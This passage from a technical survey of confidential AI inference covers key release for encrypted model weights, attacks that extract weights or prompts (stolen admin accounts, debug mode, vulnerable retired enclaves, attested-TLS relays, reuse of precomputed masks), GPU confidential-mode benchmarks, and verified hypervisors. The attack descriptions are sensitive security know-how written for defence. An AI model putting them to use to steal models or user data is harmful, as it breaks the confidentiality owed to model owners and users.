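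1. The program in the TEE copies in the encrypted weights and opens a secure connection to the key service, with the host carrying the traffic.
2. It sends the encrypted data key and an attestation that contains a new public key.
3. The service checks the attestation against its policy, decrypts the data key, and encrypts it again to the public key in the attestation.
4. The program decrypts the data key and then the weights, both inside the TEE.

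The host sees only ciphertext throughout. The white paper compares three places to run the key service.

| Where the key service runs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service, in the model owner's account | Convenient, and may already support checking attestations | An intruder in the account can edit the policy, and the provider can bypass it |
| A machine that the model owner runs | The cloud account no longer controls the key | The owner has to write the attestation checks, protect the keys and secure an outside connection |
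| Inside the inference TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | The same engineering work, and often no safe place to store the key |

With the second option, breaking into the cloud account is no longer enough to decrypt the model. The white paper goes further and says this option eliminates the risk that an attacker edits the policy. That seems too strong, because whoever administers the owner's machine can still change its rules, and the white paper also says that anyone who can edit a decryption policy can technically decrypt the model.

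RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the third option, which is also the hardest to run because some TEEs have no persistent storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the TEE running permanently with the key in its encrypted memory. For the most dangerous models, they also suggest destroying the unencrypted weights once the model is ready to deploy. An owner who did both without a backup could lose the model in a crash.

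### A stolen administrator account

Suppose a model owner uses AWS's key service, with a policy that releases the data key only to an enclave with the approved measurement. An attacker then steals an administrator's password for the owner's AWS account. In the white paper's example, the attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which key protects them. One edit to that key's policy gives the attacker permission to decrypt. The attacker can then download the weights, have the service decrypt the data key, and decrypt the model on any computer.

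The owner loses the model even though encryption, measurement and isolation all work as designed. The attacker never touches the TEE, which keeps producing valid attestations. A bribed administrator could carry out the same attack without having to steal anything first.

In this example, the lawyer's settlement stays safe because the client encrypts it to a key that only the TEE holds. But the white paper also describes designs in which clients encrypt prompts with a key from the key service. In those designs, a similar edit would expose the prompts.

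Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend strictly limiting who can edit the policy and logging every decryption, though logging can only help catch a thief, not recover stolen weights. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the model. This gives an attacker less time to use the service, but it would not help much if the stolen account could also switch the service on.

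### Debug mode and retired programs

An attacker who controls the host could start the approved program in debug mode, which exposes it to inspection while it runs, and request the key. On SEV-SNP, the launch measurement and the guest's policy flags are separate fields of the attestation, so a key service that checked only the measurement might release the key. The attacker could then read the weights as the program decrypted them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if a TEE in debug mode can decrypt the weights, someone can probably also decrypt them outside a TEE.

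Retired programs allow a similar attack without debug mode. For example, version 3 of an inference server might have a bug that lets a crafted request run arbitrary code. If the operator releases version 4 but leaves version 3's measurement in the key policy, an attacker who kept a copy of version 3 can start it on genuine hardware. The key service receives a valid attestation with an accepted measurement and releases the key. The attacker then uses the old bug to take over the program and copy out the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Removing old measurements promptly prevents the attack, but an operator in the middle of an upgrade has a good reason to keep the old version working.

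### What a measurement establishes

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. Someone must still read the source code, confirm that it produces the measured program, and check that everyone is offered the same program.

The source review comes first. If only the model owner and the service provider can see the code, each can check that the program does not favour the other, but the user cannot check it. Making the code open source lets the user, or an expert the user trusts, check it too.

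With a reproducible build, outsiders can confirm that the running program comes from the reviewed code. Without one, an intruder on the build server could add a function that copies prompts, and even the company might not know. Every stage has to be reproducible, including compiling the code, assembling the container and packaging the final image. Where this isn't possible, analysts can use binary analysis tools to compare the program with its source, but this takes more work and is probably less conclusive.

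Identical builds can still share a flaw if everyone uses the same compromised tools. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic white paper cites a 2016 talk by Aumasson and Merino, who found that build tools for SGX enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. The white paper recommends starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries the program needs, which also leaves reviewers with less code to read.

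An operator could publish a clean program and run it for almost everyone, but give the lawyer's client the measurement of a special version that records prompts. If clients accept only measurements that appear in an append-only public log, the operator has to publish the special version too, and an auditor could notice it. The log deters an operator only if somebody reads it. Services differ a good deal in how much they publish.

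### Attested TLS and the identity of the server

The checks so far establish that a suitable TEE exists and produced a particular key. The client also needs to know that this TEE is at the other end of its connection. Many systems check this with attested TLS, which adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors reported serious flaws in attested TLS.

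A TLS connection starts with a handshake. The client sends a value gˣ, the server sends gʸ, and both sides use these to compute a shared secret, gˣʸ, that an eavesdropper cannot compute. The server then sends a certificate with its public key and signs the handshake so far with the matching private key. The two sides start using the application traffic key, which would protect the lawyer's prompt, only after these steps. Attestation evidence can be generated before the handshake, sent during it, or sent after it.

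*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed standard called TLS-a. Both replace the usual certificate, which shows who the server belongs to, with attestation evidence, which shows only what hardware and software the server runs. Sardar and a co-presenter explain in slides for FOSDEM (2026), a software conference, that the measurement does not include the server's hostname, so an attacker can divert the client to a different data centre.

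Suppose an attacker installs the approved software on a genuine TEE in his own building and redirects the lawyer's traffic there. The attestation is valid, so the client connects. The attacker still cannot read the prompt through software, but he can physically attack the hardware. Keeping the normal certificate as well as the attestation makes this diversion harder.

### The formal model

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied relay attacks, in which an attacker obtains evidence from a genuine TEE and passes it off as their own. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated property. It assumes the attacker can read, block and forge messages. ProVerif can find attacks that a human reviewer overlooks, but it can miss programming errors because it analyses the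 protocol's design and not a product's code.

The model covers TLS 1.3 connections in which the server attests to the client. It uses a version of the protocol that already fixes the diversion attacks, so any attack found in it is a different one. It excludes client authentication and pre-shared keys. The modeled attacker can obtain the private key that the server uses to sign the handshake.

The property that Sardar and colleagues tested is:

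∀ ev, x, y: Client(ev, x) ∧ Server(ev, y) → x = y

In words, if the client accepts evidence ev on a connection with secret x, and the TEE issued the same evidence on a connection with secret y, then x and y must be equal. If they can differ, the client and the TEE may be on different connections with an attacker between them.

The property has three versions, depending on which secret has to match. Level 1 uses gˣʸ, level 2 uses the client's handshake traffic key, and level 3 uses the client's application traffic key. Each level implies the ones below it. Level 3 matters most for the lawyer because that key protects the prompt.

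### Seven ways to bind evidence to a connection

Sardar and colleagues tested seven choices of what to put in the report data.

| No. | Contents of the report data | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI system, as listed in July 2026 |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce from the client | – |
| 3 | The early exporter, a value computed from the client's opening message | – |
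| 4 | The server's public key | – |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier version of a proposed internet standard |

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) report in a later document, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, that none of the seven is secure. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises TLS. The IETF hasn't endorsed it, but the underlying paper passed peer review at the ESORICS conference. The draft also reports that several IETF participants reproduced the results, some with their own formal models.

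All seven choices are weak because none contains a secret shared by the client and the server. Nonces and public keys are not secret. The early exporter depends only on the client's opening message, which the server has not yet answered.

### The relay attack and its preconditions

The difficulty of the attack depends heavily on the binding. With the first binding, the lawyer's client connects to the attacker, who copies the client's nonce into his own connection to a genuine TEE. The TEE returns evidence containing that nonce, and the attacker forwards it to the client, which accepts it and encrypts the prompt to the attacker. The attacker only has to intercept the client's traffic and request evidence from a genuine TEE, which a malicious host can do easily without stealing anything.

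With the fourth binding, the evidence contains the server's public key, so the attacker needs the matching private key to sign the handshake. The sixth binding adds a nonce, but the attacker can forward it, so the private key is still the only obstacle. This is the case in Cocos AI. Miladinovic and colleagues agree that their protocol's security depends entirely on the key never leaking, and that the attestation adds no protection if it leaks.

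Stealing the key during the attack would be difficult in practice. Cocos AI generates it only after the client's opening message arrives, so the attacker has to extract or predict it before the handshake times out. The key is used only for signing, so it can't decrypt recorded sessions. An attacker who can read a TEE's memory well enough to find a key may also be able to read the prompts there directly, in which case the relay adds little.

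The attack matters more if the key can leak without the rest of the memory. Sardar and colleagues list several ways this could happen, including software that receives its key from outside the TEE, a bug in the program, and a virtual machine cloned together with the state of its random number generator. They also mention a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while reporting success. Attestation would not reveal a weak key, because AMD's firmware signs the report data without interpreting it. They do not claim that the Zen 5 fault has exposed a key in any attested-TLS product.

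Sources disagree about whether the attack needs physical access. According to the draft, attestation inside the handshake fails "even without physical access". OffSeq's vulnerability tracker entry, *CVE-2026-33697*, says that an attacker needs physical access or an advanced side-channel or transient-execution attack. This is compatible with the draft, since some side-channel attacks run entirely in software. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper by other researchers, says that for well-designed bindings the key can leak only through a physical attack. But this conclusion depends on the paper's assumptions about the TEE, and such assumptions fail in the draft's examples.

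### CVE-2026-33697 and the affected products

The researchers reported the problem to a vendor on 7 October 2025, and the public vulnerability record appeared on 26 March 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity 7.5 out of 10 and classifies the attack as highly complex and requiring local access. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists ways to reduce the risk, such as updating firmware and using stricter attestation policies, but no complete workaround.

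Sardar and colleagues compare the score with those of published attacks on TEE hardware, the highest of which is 5.9, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is not very convincing, because two of the hardware attacks on their list have no score and a relay attack on Cocos AI first requires a leaked key, which might come from a hardware attack.

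The September draft lists 14 published vulnerability entries, but they cover fewer than 14 separate flaws. Three describe the original Cocos AI problem in different databases. Five more, from a company called Privasys, seem to describe one flaw in five software packages.

The most severe entries are about other mistakes. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its verifier for AMD hardware could accept evidence with empty report data, and therefore not tied to any key or nonce. Edgeless Systems disclosed that automatically generated policies in Contrast did not detect every substituted program image. This is a policy error that moving attestation to another part of the connection would not obviously fix. Both mistakes are probably easier to exploit than a protocol flaw that depends on a stolen key.

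Meta's system, which SC Media UK identifies as Private Processing, the system that provides AI features for WhatsApp, is harder to assess. By the researchers' classification, its earlier design used the first binding and was vulnerable to the relay attack that needs no stolen key. Its updated specification improves on this by using the sixth, but the September draft still lists Meta and Contrast as vulnerable. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack.

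### Replies and fixes

Cocos AI's developers accepted the findings, but argue that the attack needs a sophisticated adversary and that checks on the hardware and software remain valid. In the medium term, they plan to adopt Sardar and colleagues' proposal to tie the evidence to the server's signature on the handshake, which they expect to reach level 2 and stop the relay attack. But in July, Sardar and colleagues argued that level 2 is insufficient, because the handshake traffic key does not protect application data, and that attestation inside the handshake cannot reach level 3. Cocos AI's longer-term plan to explore attestation after the handshake therefore looks more promising.

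Once the handshake is complete, both sides can derive a value, called an exporter, from the connection's secrets. The TEE puts this value in the report data, and the client compares it with its own. In a relay, the client and the TEE each have a separate connection to the attacker, so their values differ and the client rejects the evidence. This should work even if the attacker has stolen the server's TLS key. The client has to withhold the prompt until the check succeeds, because the connection opens before attestation finishes.

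Privasys moved to this approach on 4 September 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype was archived in July, and one affected IETF proposal was withdrawn the next day. A successor proposal keeps attestation inside the handshake and adds a second round afterwards. Sardar and colleagues object that the second round may stop relays by itself, which would make the first an unnecessary complication. SC Media UK reports that the IETF's attestation working group is adding formal verification to its work.

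Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies on behalf of Anjuna, another vendor, that the flaw affects one way of binding attestation to a connection, not the hardware. He recommends attesting a machine before giving it secrets, which he says Anjuna already does. Anjuna has a commercial interest in this argument, but the distinction is sound. The key-release procedure described by Pattern Labs and Anthropic has a similar advantage. The service encrypts the data key to the public key in the attestation, so an attacker who relays the evidence can't decrypt the data key without the matching private key. *OpenPcc* protects prompts in much the same way.

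The client cannot learn from either approach who physically controls the machine. *TEE Anchor* proposes that a trusted organisation vouch for its own machines, so that a client can reject a genuine TEE in an attacker's building. A client could also accept only chips on an approved list, but participants in the IETF discussion have asked how the client would obtain the legitimate identifiers.

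## Prototypes and benchmarks with the GPU inside or outside the trusted part

Designers of a confidential inference system can put the GPU inside the TCB and let it process the lawyer's settlement in plaintext, which requires a GPU with its own confidential mode. Or they can leave the GPU outside and send it only disguised numbers, which works with any GPU but leaves much more work for the TEE.

### The protected path between CPU and GPU

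NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, was the first GPU family with a confidential mode. A Hopper GPU that starts in this mode closes off a region of its memory. NVIDIA engineers explain in ACM Queue that one firewall blocks the CPU from accessing this region and most of the GPU's registers, and another blocks neighbouring GPUs from accessing the region. User programs can move data out of the region only through the GPU's copy engines, which encrypt it in hardware first.

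The CVM's private memory is equally closed to the GPU. NVIDIA's solution is a "bounce buffer", a staging area in shared memory that both sides can reach. A prompt then takes this route:

1. At startup, the GPU driver in the CVM and the GPU agree on session keys.
2. The driver encrypts the prompt's tokens and writes the ciphertext to the bounce buffer.
3. The GPU copies in the ciphertext, decrypts it and stores the plaintext in its protected memory.
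4. The GPU runs the model on the plaintext and returns the output tokens by the same route.

The driver also encrypts and signs the commands and kernels (small programs) that it sends to the GPU. The host can read or overwrite the bounce buffer, but the buffer holds only ciphertext, and altered data fails authentication.

Tinfoil (2026) explains that the GPU's cores and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package work on plaintext, so confidential mode has almost no effect on the arithmetic. Sources disagree about whether the HBM is encrypted. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, agree that the H100 leaves it unencrypted but state that its successor, the B100, encrypts it, though they had no B100 to test. *OpenPcc* describes even the H100's memory as encrypted. The firewalls keep the host's software out either way, so the disagreement matters mainly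 if an attacker has physical access.

### Measurements on a single Hopper GPU

Benchmarks usually report throughput, in tokens per second, and time to first token, the delay before an answer begins. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured both with confidential mode on and off. With one request at a time on an H100, throughput fell by 6.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and by 4.6% for a 14-billion-weight version of Phi-3, and did not change measurably for Llama-3.1-70B. The losses on an H200 were larger, at 8.8%, 6.2% and 2.3%. Time to first token rose by 18–26% for the two smaller models, but it was short to begin with. For Llama-3.1-8B on the H100, it went from 24 to 29 milliseconds.

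Zhu and colleagues conclude that the overhead shrinks as models grow. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that confidential mode adds a roughly constant delay to each token. On the H100, it added about 0.6 milliseconds per token for the 8B model and 0.7 for the 14B model. The 70B model produced only 2.5 tokens a second, or one every 400 milliseconds, so a delay of that size would be too small to detect. A faster 70B setup would probably show a larger percentage overhead.

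Most later studies found similar results. Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4.4–7.5% for Llama 2 7B on an H100. The loss was smaller for longer inputs and larger batches (more requests processed together). Schambach and colleagues saw the same trend on an H200.

*OpenPcc*'s prototype also attests the node and encrypts traffic between client and node. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size, the median loss in generation speed was 3.8%, and the median increase in time to first token was 6.7%. The increase was below 1% for the largest workloads and 28.9% for a single 32-token prompt. *OpenPcc* attributes the worst case largely to the two-to-three-second attestation call on the first request. That explanation is doubtful because each figure is the median of 50 requests after ten warm-up requests, and one slow call cannot move such a median. The fixed overhead of sending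 commands to the GPU is a more likely cause.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports much larger losses on a rented cloud server. With a fixed number of requests in progress, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 10–17%. The paper gives the gap as 11.5–20.2% because it divides by the confidential throughput, whereas the other studies divide by the unprotected throughput. The larger of the two models tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, instead of 40. An operator who had tested only under light load could therefore buy too few GPUs.

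Wang and colleagues also report that time to first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They sent Mistral 10 requests a second and Qwen 5, but in the fixed-concurrency test neither model completed more than about 1.5 a second. If the requests were similar in both tests, the server was badly overloaded and most of the delay was queueing. The average times to first token, about 280 to 504 seconds, fit this explanation, but they are a poor guide to the wait on a service with enough capacity. Wang and colleagues did not profile the system, so the cause of the throughput loss is unknown, though untuned software could explain it.

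### Why small batches suffer

A language model writes one token at a time for each request in the batch, and the CPU has to launch many kernels for each step. In confidential mode, every launch command crosses an encrypted channel to the GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai timed these launches on a B200, from the generation after Hopper. A launch took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, regardless of how much work the kernel did. They cite *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, as evidence that the H100 has the same kind of command path.

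Let t be the time for one step without protection, n the number of launches in it, and c the extra cost per launch, about 12 microseconds. The share of throughput lost is then

n·c / (t + n·c).

For example, Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B with eight requests at a time in vLLM, a widely used inference server. Without protection, a step took 4.5 milliseconds and involved about 185 launches. With protection, those launches add 2.2 milliseconds, so the formula predicts a 33% loss of throughput. Measured throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second, also about 33%.

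A larger batch makes each step longer without adding many launches. If the step took 20 milliseconds, the same 185 launches would reduce throughput by only 10%. A service with few simultaneous users therefore loses the largest share of its throughput.

The 12 microseconds is a minimum. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode added 3.7 milliseconds to each step, or about 20 microseconds per launch. With eight GPUs in one confidential partition, it added about 31 microseconds per launch.

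A CUDA graph can avoid most of this overhead by recording a sequence of kernels so that the CPU can launch them all with one command. In the synthetic test, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

Another software problem, in the popular inference server SGLang, caused an even larger loss. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, this copy blocks the scheduler and leaves the GPU idle. With the standard version of SGLang, Qwen3-8B lost 34% of its throughput at 16 simultaneous requests and 39% at 64, so larger batches did not reduce the loss.

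Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread and made some smaller changes. With these patches, Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1% in one series of tests. In another series, which varied the length of prompts and answers, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. The patches were not yet standard when Asad and Grunseid wrote, so an operator who switched on confidential mode without them could lose a third of the server's capacity.

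### Why loading the weights is slow

While a model generates text, mostly commands and a few tokens cross the link between CPU and GPU. But loading a model sends all its weights across, and the CPU has to encrypt every byte. NVIDIA's current driver uses about one processor core per GPU for this. Using more threads doesn't help, and with 16 threads, transfers to the GPU slowed from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes a second.

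Asad and Grunseid report that transfers to the GPU in confidential mode ran at about 10 gigabytes a second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so at these speeds the transfer alone would take about 3 seconds without protection and between 14 and 40 seconds with it.

This overhead hardly affects a service that loads one model at startup, but it recurs in a service that often switches between models or keeps some of the weights in CPU memory. A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU access the CVM's private memory directly over an encrypted link, without a bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid expect this to remove much of the overhead, but their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

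### Several GPUs

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results derived from the prompt, so the links between GPUs need protection too. Hopper GPUs protect these links poorly. According to Chrapek and colleagues, secure traffic between H100s has to pass through the host. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode puts eight GPUs and four switches in one CVM but leaves NVLink traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed.

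Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink in hardware. Asad and Grunseid found that this encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct copies between B200s by 11–18% and raised the delay for a short write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For operations in which all the GPUs exchange data at once, they report a loss of about 10%, but their bandwidth figures imply 13–16%. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, however, describes the speed as close to that of the unencrypted link.

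The effect on a whole service is smaller, because the GPUs spend only part of their time communicating. MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights, lost about 3% of its throughput on eight B200s. On four, it lost 1.5% and ran at 94% of the eight-GPU speed, so using more GPUs than a model needs adds overhead for little benefit.

In this setup, confidential mode no longer slows small batches the most. On eight GPUs, it had no measurable effect with one or eight simultaneous requests, but reduced throughput by about 5% with 64 or more. The patched software had already removed most of the launch overhead, and the GPUs exchange more encrypted data when batches are larger.

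The loss was also high for short answers, at 14% for 256-token answers compared with 1% for 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens, so the percentage loss is smaller. However, single runs are noisy. The same configuration lost 4.8% in one run, 1.1% in another and about 3% in repeated tests.

NVIDIA published its own Blackwell figures in 2026, for the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5 on an HGX B300 server. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, the loss was 2.0% at four simultaneous requests and 7.5% at 128. With 8,192-token prompts, it stayed between 1.0% and 3.6%. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of the unprotected speed, but its worst result was 92.5%. The results table omits time to first token, and the unprotected baseline ran without one of SGLang's memory options, so it may not have been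 as fast as possible. Even so, the results are close to Asad and Grunseid's.

| Study | GPU | Models | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200 | 8B to 70B | 0–9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| *OpenPcc* | One H100 | Llama 3 8B | 3.8% (median) |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7B and 30B | 10–17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
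| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3%, up to 14% for short answers |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

The software seems to matter more than the GPU generation. An operator with a patched inference server can expect to lose a few per cent of performance, which is unlikely to make a law firm's assistant unaffordable.

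### Running the model on the CPU alone

An operator can also run the whole model without a GPU, on a processor with SGX or TDX, which removes NVIDIA from the TCB. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on an Intel server and measured throughput losses of 4.8–6.2% with SGX and 5.5–10.7% with TDX. Running in a virtual machine, even an unprotected one, accounted for up to about half of the TDX loss.

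When a model needed the memory of two processors, TDX's overhead rose to 12–24% and SGX's to as much as 230%. Traffic between the processors needs encryption, and the TEE software also did not keep data in the memory closest to the processor using it. Llama 2 70B, which did not fit in one processor's memory, generated text more slowly than the average person reads.

At cloud prices, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with TDX when it handled one short request at a time. The difference disappeared at a batch size of 128, and longer inputs also favoured the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues, who received hardware and other support from Intel, recommend CPUs for small models with strict security needs. Models with hundreds of billions of weights would be far too slow on a CPU, so their operators need accelerators.

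### Slalom and the masked prompt

In 2019, when no GPU had a confidential mode, Tramèr and Boneh published Slalom, a system that lets a TEE use an untrusted GPU. The GPU does the large matrix multiplications, and the TEE does everything else. The TEE adds random numbers, called a mask, to the data before each multiplication and removes their effect afterwards.

Slalom works with whole numbers modulo a prime, so numbers wrap around to zero when they reach the prime. For example, suppose the prime is 11, the weights are W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the secret input is x = (5, 6). The TEE needs Wx, and has chosen a random mask r = (7, 1) and computed Wr = (9, 3) in advance.

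1. The TEE adds the mask to the input. x + r = (12, 7), which is (1, 7) modulo 11.
2. The GPU receives (1, 7), multiplies it by W and returns (15, 31), which is (4, 9) modulo 11.
3. The TEE subtracts Wr. (4, 9) − (9, 3) = (−5, 6), which is (6, 6) modulo 11.

The direct calculation gives the same answer, since Wx = (17, 39), or (6, 6) modulo 11.

The GPU could also return a wrong result, so the TEE checks it with Freivalds' algorithm. The TEE picks a secret vector s, here (2, 3), and computes sW = (0, 5) in advance. If the GPU's answer y = (4, 9) is correct, s·y must equal sW·(1, 7) modulo 11. Here s·y = 8 + 27 = 35 and sW·(1, 7) = 0 + 35 = 35, so both equal 2 modulo 11. The check needs only a few multiplications per number, whereas repeating the GPU's work would take thousands in a real model.

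A wrong answer can pass the check. If the GPU returned (5, 1), the left side would be 10 + 3 = 13, which is also 2 modulo 11. But if the TEE picks s uniformly at random and keeps it hidden from the GPU, any given wrong answer passes with probability 1/11. With a prime near two billion instead of 11, the probability falls to about one in two billion.

If the TEE picks r uniformly at random and never reuses it, x + r is also uniformly random and reveals nothing about x. Keeping the prompt secret then doesn't require trusting the GPU, and the TEE will almost certainly detect a wrong answer from it. The GPU can still observe the size and timing of each calculation.

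The GPU also holds the weights W in plaintext, so Slalom does not protect them from whoever controls the GPU. This is acceptable for the lawyer if the assistant uses a public model, but not for a company that wants to keep its model secret.

Slalom is also hard to apply to language models. Their attention layers multiply numbers derived from the prompt by each other, so there is no fixed W for which the TEE could prepare in advance. The data also has to travel between the TEE and GPU at every layer.

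### Why a fixed set of masks is unsafe

The TEE needs Wr to remove the mask r, and computing Wr takes as much work as computing Wx. Slalom computes Wr ahead of time but still needs a new mask for every multiplication. One possible shortcut is to prepare a few masks once and combine them in random proportions for each use.

In the example above, suppose every mask is a random multiple of (7, 1). An attacker who knows this can choose c = (1, 4). Since c·(7, 1) = 11, which is 0 modulo 11, multiplying by c cancels every mask. The GPU receives (1, 7), and c·(1, 7) = 29, which matches c·x = 5 + 24 = 29. The attacker learns that c·x is 7 modulo 11, an exact equation about the secret input, whichever multiple the TEE used. With ten masks and an input of 14,336 numbers, the attacker would get 14,326 such equations.

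Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, used this weakness to attack systems that try to hide the weights or check the GPU's work. Their main target is a design modelled on TransLinkGuard, which protects a company's model on a customer's device. The owner shuffles the weight matrices in a secret order and gives the GPU only the shuffled version. The TEE stores the order and rearranges the data to match, adding a mask to hide the order from the GPU.

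Saini and colleagues measured how much time reusing masks saves. Llama-3-8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token from a 128-token prompt when each mask was new, and 3.6 seconds when masks were combinations of precomputed ones.

The attacker in their model controls the GPU and so decides what data the TEE receives from it. The attack on one layer has four steps:

1. The attacker sends the TEE a vector of zeros slightly more times than there are masks. Each reply is a mask and nothing else.
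2. From these replies, the attacker computes a filter that cancels every possible mask, like c in the example.
3. The attacker sends a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, and applies the filter to the reply. The result shows where the TEE moved the 1.
4. The attacker repeats this for every position until the whole secret order is known.

The table gives the results for ten masks, using a program that ran on a single processor thread.

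| Model | Queries per layer | Minutes per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 |

If every layer took equally long, the 32 layers of Llama-3 8B would take a little over three hours, and the 126 layers of the 405B model about nine days. The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens a second without the TEE, compared with 18 for the protected version.

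Using more masks made the attack take proportionally longer, and using a random subset each time increased the number of queries it needed. Both versions still failed every time once the attacker had enough samples.

A related attack defeats the integrity checks in two other systems, Soter and TSQP. Both systems mix test inputs whose answers are known into the GPU's work, and build these tests from a small fixed set. Saini and colleagues identify the tests by collecting two batches of traffic and finding the pattern common to both. A malicious GPU can then answer the tests correctly and tamper with everything else.

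Saini and colleagues ran the attacks on simulations of these protocols, not the original software. Soter and TSQP use a fixed set of tests, but for TransLinkGuard, they assume that a practical version would reuse masks for speed. Their results show that reusing masks this way is unsafe. The attacks do not break Slalom's single-use masks, but those masks are what make Slalom slow for large models.

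### Small isolation layers and machine-checked proofs

ASGARD, a 2025 system by Moon, Kim, Jung and Song, brings an accelerator into the TEE without needing a confidential mode in the accelerator. It is designed for phones and similar devices with Arm processors. A hypervisor gives a protected virtual machine direct control of the device's neural processor and blocks the ordinary operating system from accessing either. The prototype ran on a commercial Rockchip chip with very little added delay. Because the accelerator computes on unmasked data, ASGARD avoids the overhead of masking, but the hypervisor has to be trusted. Moon and colleagues therefore removed as much unnecessary code from the TCB as they could.

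A small hypervisor or kernel is also easier to verify mathematically. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof in 2009 that the C code meets its specification. Murray and colleagues proved in 2013 that the kernel can prevent information from flowing between programs it is supposed to separate. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly and do not rule out leaks through timing.

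Other proofs are closer to confidential computing. In 2021, Li and colleagues split KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, into a small trusted core and a large untrusted remainder, and proved that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines even if the remainder is malicious. A 2022 project verified a prototype of the firmware behind Arm's version of the CVM. AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine applies the same idea to a commercial cloud.

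These proofs could make it much safer to trust a hypervisor, which users of AWS Nitro Enclaves already have to do. But they cover only the layer that separates virtual machines from each other and from the host, not the other trusted parts of an AI service, such as the GPU's firmware and driver or the inference server.

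## Laboratory attacks by a malicious host using software alone

A provider that dumps the memory of the lawyer's protected virtual machine gets ciphertext, as long as the processor's protections work. Researchers have repeatedly defeated those protections on AMD and Intel processors using only software that the host controls. The usual claim should be strongest against such attacks, because both companies tell customers not to trust the hypervisor or the BIOS, the firmware that configures a server as it boots.

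In a dissertation on commercial TEEs, Wilke (2025) distinguishes access restrictions, which are meant to stop software outside the TEE, from memory encryption, which is meant to stop physical attacks. The strongest software attacks defeat the access restrictions. Memory encryption then does not protect the data, because the attacker gets the chip itself to decrypt it.

### From CacheWarp to StackWarp

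CacheWarp (2023) was the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. It used a processor instruction that discards recent changes in the cache before they reach memory, so the guest kept using older values. This let an attacker break into encrypted virtual machines and gain administrator rights inside them. AMD fixed the flaw on SEV-SNP processors with new microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions.

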